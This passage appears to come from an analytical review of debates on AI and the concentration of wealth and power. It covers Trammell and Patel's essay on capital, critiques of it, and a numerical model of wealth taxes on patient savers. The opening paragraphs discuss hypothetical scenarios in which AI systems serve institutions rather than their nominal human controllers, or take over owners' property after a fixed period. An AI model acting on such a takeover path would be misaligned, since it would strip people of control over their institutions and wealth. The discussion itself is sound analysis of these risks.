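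The authors also questioned whether formal power would continue to be real power. They expected a government's AI systems to serve the institution rather than the people nominally in charge of it. They compared this to Britain, where officials still collect taxes in the king's name although the king no longer decides how to spend them. Davidson wondered why the people in charge wouldn't see this coming and change the AI's goals. Another commenter disputed the comparison with kings, because Charles I and James II lost their power through rebellion rather than through a process too gradual to notice.

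One of the replies involves impatient owners, who might accept a deal in which they stay rich and powerful for a hundred years and their AI then takes over everything they own. If many people made such deals, patient owners might have to make similar ones to keep up, but only if the deals brought an advantage they couldn't get another way. An owner with an obedient AI could let it run everything for a century and still leave the wealth to human heirs.

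Davidson has the better argument about ownership. Competition between firms doesn't force an owner to give property to an AI system that is willing to work without it. The reply to Davidson is stronger on politics. Thellusson and the abbots also had good legal titles, but those titles were worth only as much as judges and kings allowed. Still, what they lost went to other people, which fits Davidson's prediction of concentrated power better than it fits a world where no human has power.

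### Capital in the 22nd Century

*Capital in the 22nd Century* (2025), an essay by the economist Philip Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, considers what happens to wealth if human owners do keep it. It starts from Thomas Piketty's argument that inequality tends to grow because the rich save more than the poor and earn higher returns. Trammell and Patel think Piketty was probably wrong about the past. As people built more machines, they needed more workers to run them, so wages rose and the return on each further machine fell. If AI and robots can do everything workers do, owners can keep reinvesting without a shortage of labour pushing down their returns.

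In Becker's model, households without capital at least kept their wages. If AI replaced all human work, the owners of capital would receive all income. Trammell and Patel expect that those who are richest when AI replaces workers, or their heirs, would eventually own almost everything. They add that wars and wasteful heirs have broken up fortunes in the past, but AI might prevent this by making the world more stable and letting people control their wealth after they die. To keep wealth from concentrating this way, they recommend a steeply progressive tax on capital or the income from it, which would have to be global because capital can move between countries.

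One criticism of the prediction is that automation may not replace all workers. People may always prefer some human services, such as live music or care by another person, and some necessary tasks may remain hard to automate. Workers would then continue to receive some spending, but the amount would depend on how much the owners of capital wanted what only humans could provide. The criticism therefore weakens the prediction but does not reverse it.

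The history of large holdings raises a more serious doubt about the essay's forecast. A few families could own almost everything only if everyone else, or whoever controlled the army, let them. English landlords and kings acted against the Church when it had perhaps a third of the land, and Parliament acted against trusts like Thellusson's before any had grown large. People who depend on owners for everything have more reason to act than an eighteenth-century peer had, although they may have less power to do so. If they did act, the essay's proposed tax would be one of the gentler ways to prevent the outcome it forecasts.

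Some critics of the tax argue that if production depends almost entirely on capital, taxing capital may slow growth more than it does today, and that any country that stays out of a global agreement could attract investment from those that join. Others care more about how much the poorest people have than about how much the richest own. As in Bostrom's example of the robots, people with a shrinking share of a fast-growing economy could still become richer, but they would have far less influence over how the rest of the wealth was used.

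### Taxing savers

In a simpler version of the same remedy, raised in the 2019 debate about the strategy-stealing assumption, a majority who save little could tax those who save a lot. How well this works depends on what the government does with the money. A flat tax on all wealth shrinks every fortune by the same proportion, so everyone's share of wealth stays the same if the government spends the proceeds on roads or an army. Shares do change if it distributes the proceeds to people.

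Suppose 1 per cent of the population has a discount factor of 0.99 and the rest have one of 0.95. Everyone lives off their wealth and spends the fraction of it that logarithmic utility implies. Each year the government taxes all wealth at the same rate and divides the proceeds equally among everyone.

| Annual tax on wealth | Long-run share held by the patient 1 per cent |
|---|---|
| None | 100% |
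| 1% | 76% |
| 2% | 51% |
| 4% | 10% |

A tax of 1 per cent leaves the patient minority with most of the wealth. At 4 per cent the minority holds only a tenth, which is still ten times its share of the population. The tax works without anyone identifying who is patient or what they plan to do with their money, and without the majority becoming more patient.

Taxing savers requires the majority to stay in control of the government. Today a government that ignores its citizens risks strikes, unrest and lost revenue. If Kulveit and colleagues are right, obedient AI would remove much of that pressure, and the patient minority might be able to get the tax repealed once it was rich enough to influence the legislature. A majority that intended to rely on the tax would therefore do better to introduce it while the government still depended on its votes and work.

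Obedient AI could help a tax office collect more thoroughly by tracing ownership through thousands of companies. It could just as well help owners split a fortune among those companies or move it abroad. Splitting would make a tax that applies only above a wealth threshold easier to avoid than a flat one, because each part could stay below the threshold.
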